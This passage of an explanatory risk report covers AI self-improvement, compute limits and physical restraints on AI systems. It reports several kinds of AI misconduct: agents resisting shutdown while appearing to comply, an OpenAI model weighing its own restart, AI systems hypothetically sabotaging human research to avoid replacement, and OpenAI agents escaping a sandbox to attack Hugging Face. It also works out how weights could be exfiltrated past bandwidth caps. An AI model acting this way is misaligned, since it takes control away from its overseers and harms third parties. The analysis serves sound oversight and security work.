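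Epoch's central estimates for other fields, which are less relevant to current AI, were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimization), 1.6 for the amount of data that trial-and-error learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson also calculate a figure of about 4 for algorithms in general by dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. They advise being especially cautious about that figure.

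Their best guess of *r* for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4. They reach it by raising estimates based on training efficiency, which leaves out new capabilities and improvements made after training, such as better scaffolds. They think each of these might double *r*. The direction of these adjustments seems right, but their size is a judgment, and it matters a lot because without them the image recognition data are compatible with either acceleration or slowdown.

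### Experiments need chips

All these estimates come from years when researchers were also getting more computing power, which they used to run more and larger experiments. If the extra computing power produced part of the progress, attributing all of it to the researchers' work makes the estimates of *r* too high. Eth and Davidson call this perhaps the most notable way their argument could fail.

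A formula in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives an idea of how much this could matter. Tadepalli takes it from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

research progress ∝ labor<sup>0.55</sup> × research chips<sup>0.45</sup>

Suppose we use this formula for the rate of research in the doubling model and hold the chips fixed. When the software doubles, AI labor doubles, but research speeds up only by a factor of 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.46. Each doubling then takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 0.55</sup> times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1.82. With the image recognition estimate of 1.4, each doubling takes 12 percent longer than the one before. The formula may still overestimate progress, because under it extra labor always helps somewhat. If every idea needed a test that used a fixed amount of computing, extra researchers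 would just wait for chips.

But the calculation assumes that an experiment always takes the same amount of compute. If doubling the software's efficiency also halves the compute an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the threshold for *r* returns to 1. The disagreement therefore depends on whether informative experiments need less compute as the software improves.

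Eth and Davidson give several reasons to expect that AI systems could keep improving on fixed hardware. Researchers can often predict the results of a large training run from small ones, and OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI systems doing research could also choose better experiments and stop bad ones early. The TasteVal results are an early sign of this, since the best model needed less than half as many chip-hours as the best human expert. And some improvements, such as the scaffold changes that self-modifying agents make, don't need many chips.

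But small experiments are useful only if they resemble the system researchers want to improve. If the best models become vastly larger, an experiment on a GPT-3-sized model may reveal little about them. In addition, some algorithms help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If a company discovers such a technique and then buys many more chips, it will measure a large gain, but it would have missed most of that gain without the new chips.

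Davidson thinks this bias is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time. But even a small bias could matter if *r* is near the threshold. In another of his made-up examples, a company measures a yearly efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold, but only 2.5-fold when it tests the new algorithms at the old scale. Because *r* is a ratio of growth rates, this correction would lower an estimate of 1.4 to about 1.07, and one of 1.2 to about 0.91.

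Training time is another obstacle, since each new generation of AI can take months to train. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* calculates how much this delay matters using *R*<sub>AI</sub>, which is the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If *R*<sub>AI</sub> is above 1, improvements amplify from one development cycle to the next. In the simple doubling model, *R*<sub>AI</sub> equals *r*. However fast the research goes, the effect of a small improvement can multiply by at most *R*<sub>AI</sub> per cycle. If *R*<sub>AI</sub> is 2 and a cycle takes six months, that effect can at most double every six months. Going faster would require a shorter cycle, which better training algorithms might make possible.

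### The acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

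This doesn't show that progress would accelerate on fixed hardware. Training compute is the computation used to produce the models, whereas the compute objection is mostly about chips for experiments. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments too. Allowing for those extra chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent, by Tadepalli's calculation, and makes limits on research chips look more useful.

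The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), doubts that AI feedback caused the acceleration at all. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained at scale to reason through problems, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic adopted the same method later, which would explain why each company sped up once but the industry's leading edge did not speed up twice. This can't be the full explanation if METR is right about AI's current contribution, but METR also thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

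Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. We can't tell from Anthropic's data whether it would compound without more chips, because the company's chip supply isn't fixed.

### When the software outruns the machines

Even if research continues on fixed hardware, a company could end up with the methods for a more capable system, and perhaps even the weights, but too few machines to run it at a useful scale. *Recursive Criticality* calls the margin physical headroom, and defines it as

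*F* = *C*<sub>phys</sub> / *C*<sub>req</sub>,

the available computing capacity divided by the capacity required. When *F* is below 1, the capability can exist in software, but nobody can deploy it.

The paper illustrates this with a scenario in which software takes almost 12 years to get from broadly human-level AI to superintelligence. It assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing capacity, and that available capacity grows by about 28 percent a year, or roughly 19-fold over the whole period. The outcome depends on the headroom when the software first reaches human level:

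- If *F* is 8, capacity grows to about 150 times the human-level requirement, so the infrastructure stays ahead throughout.
- If *F* is 2, capacity reaches only about 38 times the requirement, and superintelligence has to wait roughly another four years for enough machines.
- If *F* is 0.75, even human-level AI has to wait a little over a year.

These inputs are assumptions chosen to separate the cases, and nobody knows what superintelligence would require. But the scenario shows that a shortage of machines can delay deployment without slowing software research. The end of a shortage is dangerous because, if research has continued, new machines could make several years of software progress usable at once.

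A shortage can also end without new machines, because better algorithms lower *C*<sub>req</sub>.

### Why a limit on chips weakens

A limit on chips holds back AI capabilities only as long as those capabilities need more chips than the limit allows. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the training requirement falls. They put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks, then fitted the equation

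*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is now its training compute, and *b* measures the quality of its algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in each generation shared the same algorithms and data. On average *k* was 0.168, while *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The training compute for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, every year.

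A sixfold gain each year multiplies to a 216-fold gain over three years (6 × 6 × 6). A capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train today would then take about 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The table converts these operations into a number of chips, assuming a run lasts 90 days and each H100 sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Gain over three years | H100s needed after three years |
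|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | about 32,000 |
| 2-fold | 8 | about 4,000 |
| 3-fold | 27 | about 1,200 |
| 6-fold | 216 | about 150 |
| 50-fold | 125,000 | fewer than one |

The range is this wide because the evidence is weak. Ho and colleagues' estimates run from no gain to 50-fold a year, mostly because *k* differed between Llama generations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate of two- to sixfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold. At that rate, a run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed about 1,000 in 2024. The paper concludes that monitoring has to cover more and more computing power to keep detecting the same capability. At sixfold, a limit set just below the computing power a dangerous capability needs today would probably be far too high within a year.

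Ho and colleagues also estimate how much progress would continue if training compute stopped growing. Leading models gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, and better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3. Holding training compute fixed might therefore have cut progress nearly in half, though this estimate doesn't account for having fewer chips for experiments.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes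 the training that follows a model's initial training on text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter on that post pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

The disclosure matters because 10<sup>26</sup> operations has served as a regulatory threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, warned that this threshold alone could miss capable models, and that the company has since June recommended lowering it to 10<sup>25</sup>. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the gains will cancel out that tenfold reduction in about 15 months.

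All of these figures are for the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability, so they don't imply that the hardware needed to run a model will shrink 216-fold in three years. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each still needs the memory of at least thirteen 80-gigabyte H100s, however little computing power its training took. The computing power needed to run models at a given capability also falls. In image recognition, OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15 months. But an assessor should estimate the two separately, because training requirements limit who can build a model and running requirements limit where copies could run.

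A small group of chips may not get the full 216-fold gain either. Some of the new algorithms may work well only in large training runs. Companies also keep many of their methods secret, so somebody has to obtain the algorithms first.

### What evidence would settle it

The cleanest test would be for a company to hold its research chips constant while its AI labor grew, and then measure how long each doubling of efficiency took. Short of that, several measurements would help:

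| What to measure | Chips limit progress if | Chips do not limit progress if |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gains on a fixed stock of research chips | Each doubling takes longer, despite more AI labor | Doublings take the same time or less |
| New algorithms, tested at last year's training scale | Most of their advantage disappears | Most of it remains |
| Small experiments as a guide to large runs | Researchers have to repeat important tests near full scale | Small tests reliably pick the right design |
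| Use of the chips | AI researchers wait for experiments, and more of them produce little | More AI researchers keep producing results |

Davidson has asked companies to publish the comparison in the second row. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on how companies allocate their computing power and how much of their research is done by AI. Together, these disclosures would help outsiders separate the effect of better AI researchers from the effect of more chips.

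Faster progress on benchmarks is much weaker evidence. Ho and colleagues built a method for detecting sudden accelerations, and in simulations it usually caught a doubling of speed within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations that had no acceleration. On real data, it found that the speed of progress nearly doubled around April 2024. Even if that acceleration was real, benchmark scores alone can't show whether it came from AI doing AI research.

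With careful measurement, a fixed-chip test could probably distinguish *r* = 0.7 from *r* = 1.2 in little more than half a year. At sixfold growth a year, efficiency doubles about every 4.6 months. If AI did all the research and the company then froze its chips, the next doubling would take about 6.2 months with *r* = 0.7 and 4.1 months with *r* = 1.2.

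## Asking whether it would have a reason to rebuild itself or leave

A system that can improve itself, or run on someone else's machines, will do so only if something leads it to. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, makes the best-known argument that something would. It concludes that almost any goal, however harmless, gives a capable system reason to improve itself and avoid being switched off. Here "goal" and "reason" describe how a system acts and imply nothing about feelings.

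### Why almost any goal would do

Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. Like the coffee-fetching machine, it has reason to stay switched on. It also has reason to acquire more computing power and to improve its algorithms, since a better algorithm helps in every later game. It would even resist being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The wider idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate goals is called instrumental convergence.

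Omohundro applied the argument to restraints in a March 2008 talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), where he said that a system with reason to change itself "will treat any barriers as problems to solve". He expected such a system to get past both a block on access to its own code and a built-in aversion to changing itself. He recommended accepting that these systems will improve themselves and focusing on giving them good goals.

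Many goals favor staying on because being off is only one of many possible states. Suppose a system can end up in any of 100 states, one of which is being switched off. If its goal gives each state a random value, being off has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the best state. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a more general proof by Turner and colleagues (2021) that, where shutdown is final, most reward functions (the scoring rules that define a goal) favor avoiding it. But training makes some goals much more likely than others, so the proof doesn't establish how many trained systems would resist shutdown.

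### What the argument assumes

Omohundro's conclusion assumes a system that has a stable goal, plans far ahead, and would gain more by leaving than by staying. Suppose the chess robot plays ten games a day and people will switch it off in 30 days. If it stays, it plays 300 games. If it escapes, it plays for ten years, or about 36,500 games. If it tries to escape and fails, people switch it off at once. Leaving gives more games on average whenever the chance of success is above 300/36,500, or about 0.8 percent.

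That threshold is very low, but it depends on the assumptions:

- If the robot counts only today's games, it gains nothing by leaving.
- If nobody plans to switch it off, staying also gives it 36,500 games, so any risk of failure makes leaving the worse choice.
- If the machines outside are so slow that it could play only one game a day, the threshold rises to 8.2 percent.

The last case matters for physical restraints. A shortage of suitable machines elsewhere makes escape less worthwhile as well as more difficult.

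People disagree about whether real systems have stable goals. Amodei objected that today's models do not pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University research blog, objects that a program's goal has no meaning outside the options the program searches. This is a good objection to the chess example, because an ordinary chess program considers only legal moves, and none of them protects its power cable. The objection is weaker against an agent that can run programs and send messages, because that agent's options include actions that affect its own operation.

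Designers can also counteract the drive to stay on. Suppose an AI system thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of doing one unit of good and a 40 percent chance of doing one unit of harm. Disabling its off-switch and acting would produce an average gain of 0.2 units, while leaving the switch to a person who stops only harmful actions would produce 0.6. A system that is unsure what people want therefore has reason to keep the switch working. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed that a system certain of its objective has an incentive to disable the switch unless the person is perfectly rational. Zhang and colleagues draw on this result.

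### The system's own alignment problem

Omohundro recognized that a system trying to improve itself could subtly alter its goals and, from then on, behave badly by its present standards. He expected systems to study themselves carefully before making changes. Salib (2024) goes further in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, arguing that most systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. If a system cannot align its successor, the successor could have different goals and be better at achieving them, which is the same danger people face from the system.

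According to Peter Salib, a law professor, training a successor with the same rewards may not give it the original system's goals, because training often produces a goal that differs from the one it rewards. Suppose a system is rewarded for making paper clips and learns to value bending metal into clips. It then trains a stronger successor on the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting. The successor makes more clips but fails by the original's standard because it doesn't bend metal to make them.

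Salib describes a similar case from an experiment, in which a system learned to open locked chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. A system also couldn't simply copy its learned goals into a successor, because they are spread across billions of weights that nobody can yet interpret.

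Salib argues that a system that recognizes the danger before it can align a successor will stop improving itself until it has solved alignment, while one that can align successors first never needs to stop. Salib thinks recognizing the danger is much easier than solving alignment, since most people can follow the argument but nobody has solved alignment. The paper therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human level, at least if the AIs get to decide.

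That last condition is important because models now do a substantial share of AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas they contributed little when Salib first posted the paper in May 2023. People chose the goals of that research, so this doesn't refute Salib, but it does show that a system's own reasons for caution offer little protection when its developers want a successor.

### Why a cautious system might still improve itself

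Commenters on an online version of the paper pointed out that some upgrades, such as running faster or on more processors, don't change a system's goals. Salib accepts that better hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement for the system, though a very large increase in speed might change its priorities. The paper adds that getting the hardware could take many steps in the physical world, perhaps even building a chip factory, which would give people a chance to notice.

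Software upgrades don't have that disadvantage. A system could speed up its running code with almost no risk to its goals. The Mendel Gödel Machine showed how much a better scaffold alone can achieve, and although a new scaffold might change how the system behaves, the system could test it and restore the old files. Salib's argument therefore applies mainly to retraining and designing successors, and much less to speeding up code or changing the scaffold.

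Extra copies are a harder case. They start with the same goals as the original, but Salib notes that a goal may refer to the system that has it. For example, if a system values only the metal it bends itself, a copy is a competitor. Commenters replied that a system could limit this risk by deleting each copy after a short task.

Another reply is that a system with one short, explicit goal might be able to check that its successor shares it, while a system with many subtle values could not. If so, caution would keep the systems most like us from rebuilding themselves, but not the single-minded ones. This would be a serious problem for a design such as the Gödel machine, which states its goal in its axioms. It is less clearly a problem for today's models, because even a simple goal would be hard to find in their weights.

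A system might also build a successor before it knows whether the successor would share its goal, as people do when they build stronger AI without having solved alignment. This could be a reasonable gamble. Suppose the successor would be safe from replacement but has only a 40 percent chance of sharing the original's goal. If it shares the goal, it achieves twice as much toward it as the original would if left alone, and nothing otherwise. On average, it achieves 0.8 times as much as the original would. Building it is then the better choice if the original expects a more than 20 percent chance that people will replace it before it achieves anything. Developers replace their models routinely, so a system could easily expect a chance that high.

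Finally, caution only works if nearly every system shares it, because if 99 out of 100 hold back, the remaining one can still build a successor. Salib suggests that AI systems could coordinate better than people do, because the first ones would be few and might be able to inspect each other's code. They might even sabotage human research to stop people from building stronger AI.

This would slow self-improvement but hardly reassure the systems' owners, because a system with reason to prevent its own replacement is in conflict with them even if it never improves itself. Salib's argument also gives a system little reason to stay where it is. Moving the same weights to another machine doesn't create a stronger successor, so an assessor can accept much of the argument and still expect attempts to leave.

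### Breaking a limit to finish a task

A system may break a restraint simply because the restraint prevents it from finishing an assigned task, even if it has no wish to survive and no long-term goal. Suppose someone asks an agent to complete a long calculation by Monday, but the data center is due to lose power on Sunday. Moving the calculation to other machines would complete the task. If the agent can do that and gives too little weight to whether it has permission, the task alone is enough motive. The motive may disappear on Monday, but a copy could already be running elsewhere.

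This explanation assumes much less than Omohundro's. The agent has to keep its goal only as long as the task lasts and plan only as far as the deadline. The explanation also fits what has happened so far, since the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 were trying to pass a test.

In the newest tests of models facing shutdown and similar decisions, Zhang and colleagues found that agents resisted in 26.4 percent of cases, ranging from 4 to 64 percent by model. In 43 percent of the cases where agents resisted, they appeared to comply in the conversation. In the researchers' view, the incentive to resist comes from the agent's objective rather than a survival instinct.

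The reasons that models give support the same conclusion. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates of non-compliance with requests to stop, between 0.8 and 3.6 percent in three settings. In 12 to 26 percent of those failures, the model's stated reason was that the task came first, and in another 5 to 14 percent it was that the work was nearly finished. In many others, the model treated the request as suspicious or gave no reason. A stated reason also may not be the real cause of a model's behavior, so these figures are only suggestive.

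An AI trying to continue its task can act dangerously or helpfully, as an incident at OpenAI shows. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) that an internal model working as a researcher's assistant learned that an update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart, but instead saved notes for a handover and warned the researcher. OpenAI's Marcus Williams did not regard this as misalignment, but said that a model's preparations for shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

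None of this establishes that future systems would resist shutdown at any cost. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but questions whether this supports the much stronger claim that future systems will resist even if that would cause an existential catastrophe. For example, a model that ignores a request to stop because it has one file left to save may be far from willing to harm anyone.

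### What an assessor may assume

Not every capable system is trying to escape, but a sensible starting assumption is that any system, even one without a survival instinct, may try to break a restraint that keeps it from finishing a task. The risk is higher if the task is long or open-ended, and lower if the system has a permitted way to hand over its work or ask for more time.

Even a rare motive matters if a system does enough work. If one task in 100 gives it a reason to break a restraint, and the tasks are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of 200 tasks will do so. A good record over a few dozen tasks is weak evidence that the system is safe, and so are its own assurances, given how often resistance looked like compliance.

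The chance that a restraint fails is the chance that the system tries to break it, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose one restraint would stop 99 percent of attempts and another only 10 percent. If there is a 5 percent chance that the system will try, the chances of failure are 0.05 and 4.5 percent, and both may look acceptable. If the chance of an attempt is really 50 percent, they are 0.5 and 45 percent. The second restraint was safe only as long as the system was willing to stay, which is what an assessor can measure least well. The second restraint should therefore get a much lower rating than the first, even if neither has ever failed.

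## Checking whether it is tied to one site

A copy of the system in another building would have its own electricity supply and technicians, and people would have to withdraw those too. An off-switch is therefore a much stronger restraint if the system can run in only one place.

To run elsewhere, a system needs a way to get its weights out and a suitable machine to run them on. A defender can do a lot to stop the weights from leaving, but very little about machines outside the site.

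### Slowing the file down

Weights files are very large, which helps the defender. Network speeds are in bits per second and a byte is eight bits, so a file of *S* bytes takes

*t* = 8*S* / *B*

seconds to cross a link that carries *B* bits a second. The table assumes that the file has the whole link to itself.

| What leaves | Size | At one gigabit a second | At one megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
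| A small scaffold | 1 megabyte | 0.008 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 35 billion weights at two bytes each | 70 gigabytes | 9 minutes | 6.5 days |
| A trillion weights at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Three trillion weights at one byte each | 3 terabytes | 6.7 hours | 278 days |

A slow link helps only if somebody notices the transfer before it finishes. If the link carries one megabit a second and the defenders take 30 days to notice, at most 324 gigabytes can leave. That is about a third of a one-terabyte file, and part of a weights file is worth much less than the whole. At one gigabit a second, up to 324 terabytes could leave in the same 30 days.

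In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting the outgoing bandwidth of the computers that hold its models' weights. It expects the limits to become low enough that an attacker would struggle to get the weights out undetected, even after breaking into much of the rest of the company's systems.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft security standard from March 2026, goes further. It proposes keeping the weights of the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections, in enclosures that each occupy a single facility. The hardware itself would cap outgoing bandwidth, and this cap should hold even if every other measure fails. The draft counts a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but leaves measures aimed specifically at such models to later versions. According to the draft, larger transfers would have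 to travel on encrypted drives, so companies might no longer be able to train one model across several distant sites.

A company also has to send customers what the model writes, and a strict cap on uploads could interfere with that. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates how much data the company would need to send. In its example, a future model's weights take up 100 terabytes, and the model writes a short book of 100,000 word fragments for each of the world's eight billion people. If the company could compress those 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> fragments to 0.1 bits each, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

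The result depends heavily on the compression. In a small experiment for the post, the compressed text used less than one bit per fragment, but getting down to 0.1 bits looked unlikely without further measures. At one bit per fragment, the books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the weights, and a cap on the total would no longer be enough by itself. An attacker would still have to take over nearly all the outgoing traffic without anyone noticing. Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out everything short of physical theft, and about a 60 percent chance that they would be a useful line of defense.

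*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable model would only answer short questions from a weaker one, which would write the text that users see. The reasoning is that if only 10 gigabytes ever leave a data center, nobody can steal more than that by any method. For a three-terabyte model, 10 gigabytes is about 0.3 percent of the file.

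### Why smaller files weaken the limit

The time a bandwidth cap adds to copying a model out is proportional to the model's size. If better algorithms allow a model with half as many weights to do the same work, it can be copied out in half the time. Under a cap of one megabit a second, copying out a trillion-weight model would take three months. The Qwen model that outscored GPT-5 in the Mendel experiment is only 70 gigabytes, so copying it out would take less than a week.

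Redwood Research also points out that companies use smaller models far more heavily for their size. A popular small model may output many times more data than its weights contain, so a cap tight enough to protect the weights would also block its customers.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression could cut the time needed to steal a model from months to days, though they tested it mainly on small models. A defender should therefore base the cap on the smallest file from which someone could restore the model, which may be much smaller than the file on the company's disks.

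The cap does almost nothing to contain a scaffold, training code or a written description of a new algorithm, because these files are small enough to leave in seconds. Many of a self-improving system's gains may be in such files. An improved scaffold attached to a model already available outside would not be a copy of the original system and might be considerably weaker, but it could still have much of what the original had learned about organizing its work.

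In an April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, whose weights take up several terabytes, Anthropic thought that any one attempt by the model to copy itself out was somewhat unlikely to succeed. But it rated the security of the weights, together with its monitoring, as only a weak reason for confidence. It relied more on the model's apparent lack of motive and the limited harm an escaped copy could do, neither of which is a physical restraint.

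Anthropic built its security program to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies, and does not claim that it can stop governments or sophisticated insiders. A capable model working inside the company is in some ways more like an insider than an outside attacker, and Anthropic occasionally gives Mythos Preview fairly sensitive access.

### What a copy needs at the other end

The largest models need a lot of memory to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about three trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The weights would fill the memory of 38 H100s at one byte each, or 19 at half a byte each. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 11 would hold the one-byte version and six would hold the half-byte version. Even allowing for working memory, the half-byte version could probably run on a single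 server with eight B300s.

At the rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 38 H100s would cost $95 an hour, or about $830,000 a year, which is expensive for a household but not for a business.

Some designs reduce the calculation a model needs but not the memory. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which K3.1 Pro builds on, as a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model uses only some of its weights for each word fragment, but the next fragment may need different ones, so the machine has to keep them all in memory.

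A computer with too little memory to hold the weights could read them from its disk as needed, but this would be very slow. At 10 gigabytes a second, reading three terabytes takes five minutes. Even if each fragment of text needed only 2 percent of the weights, reading them would take six seconds, which limits the computer to about 600 fragments an hour. An agent that slow would have trouble with most of the work that makes today's agents useful or dangerous.

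Training takes far more chips than running a copy. The training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations considered earlier would occupy about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. Suppose the model uses 100 billion weights for each fragment:

1. Running the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per fragment.
2. Training takes about three times as many, because the training program also works out how to correct each weight.
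3. At 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per fragment, the run gets through about 170 trillion fragments.
4. A single copy writing 50 fragments a second would need more than 100,000 years to write that many.

Writing at that speed takes 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, a fortieth of what each H100 sustains in the training run. The copy needs its 38 chips for their memory and leaves most of their computing capacity unused, so the same chips could serve many conversations at once. The 32,000 training chips would make more than 800 groups of 38, each enough to run a copy. Someone with too few chips to train a frontier model may therefore still have enough to run one.

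Anthropic notes that an escaped copy would also have to keep buying or stealing computing time without being caught, which would take sustained work near or beyond the limits of Mythos Preview's abilities. This is a good reason to doubt that a model like Mythos Preview could last long outside, but that judgment is about a model from April 2026 and could soon be out of date for its successors. It also applies only if the copy gets no help, since a person or company that wanted to run it could pay for its computing time.

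### Models with no site

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so no single site restrains it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that three days after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand had exceeded the company's computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscriptions. One company's supply of machines then limited how many people could use the model, but Moonshot planned to release the weights a week later, which would let other organizations run and modify it on their own machines.

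The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores from closed models. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, using its own capabilities index, found a similar average gap of four months since January 2026.

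So even a perfect barrier around a closed model may give people only three or four months before an open-weight model with similar benchmark scores is available everywhere. The barrier still has value after that, because the open-weight model will have been trained differently and may lack the abilities or motives that made the closed one dangerous. Benchmark scores can miss these differences. Companies may also have unreleased models that are further ahead. But if the danger comes from a general level of capability, protecting one company's weights only delays it.

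Developers can remove some dangerous abilities before releasing a model. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks on software before releasing the weights. This is a sensible precaution, but anyone with the weights and enough chips can retrain the model, and Moonshot can't withdraw copies already downloaded.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

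In July 2026, OpenAI agents left the environment meant to isolate them and broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were taking a cybersecurity test on virtual machines that were supposed to have no internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have because the purpose was to measure what they could do.

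The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An unreleased internal OpenAI model did most of this. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the incident at OpenAI's request, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

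OpenAI took a long time to understand what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices agents using the internet without permission |
| July 5 | After an outage, the security team repairs the affected service, unaware of the wider problem, and testing later resumes |
| July 11 to 13 | The attack on Hugging Face is at its height |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a breach |
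| July 19 | An OpenAI alert flags suspicious activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to the breach at Hugging Face |

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible.

The delay matters for any defense that depends on noticing a slow transfer. In the nine days between July 11 and July 20, a link of one megabit per second could carry 97 gigabytes, enough for the Qwen model but only a small part of a three-terabyte one. A link of one gigabit per second could carry 97 terabytes.

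These figures illustrate the risk, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model's weights were stolen or that a copy was set up elsewhere. The agents acted on other companies' computers, but the model apparently still depended on OpenAI's chips, and OpenAI could stop the test runs once it understood the problem. The incident is strong evidence that agents can get out of a software enclosure, but much weaker evidence that a model could keep itself running outside one.

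It also doesn't show how often the same models would behave this way with their usual safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI designed both tests after it knew what to look for, so the results may overstate how well the safeguards would have worked in July.

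There is a lot to support the view that the incident is stronger evidence of poor isolation than of powerful AI. The test machines were never physically cut off, because they stayed connected to a shared internal service that could reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring of the agents' reasoning did not cover the test, and the people who responded in early July did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. Forlini calls the monitoring inadequate. OpenAI says in its defense that it had tested the enclosure and that the agents combined several previously unknown flaws.

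Both accounts can be true, and together they favor physical isolation. A company can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about, but a flaw in the software that controls outside connections doesn't matter if no cable leads outside. OpenAI's test environment had nothing like the isolation in the draft SL5 standard, so the incident is poor evidence of how well that isolation would work, though it is better evidence of what companies do when isolation is inconvenient.

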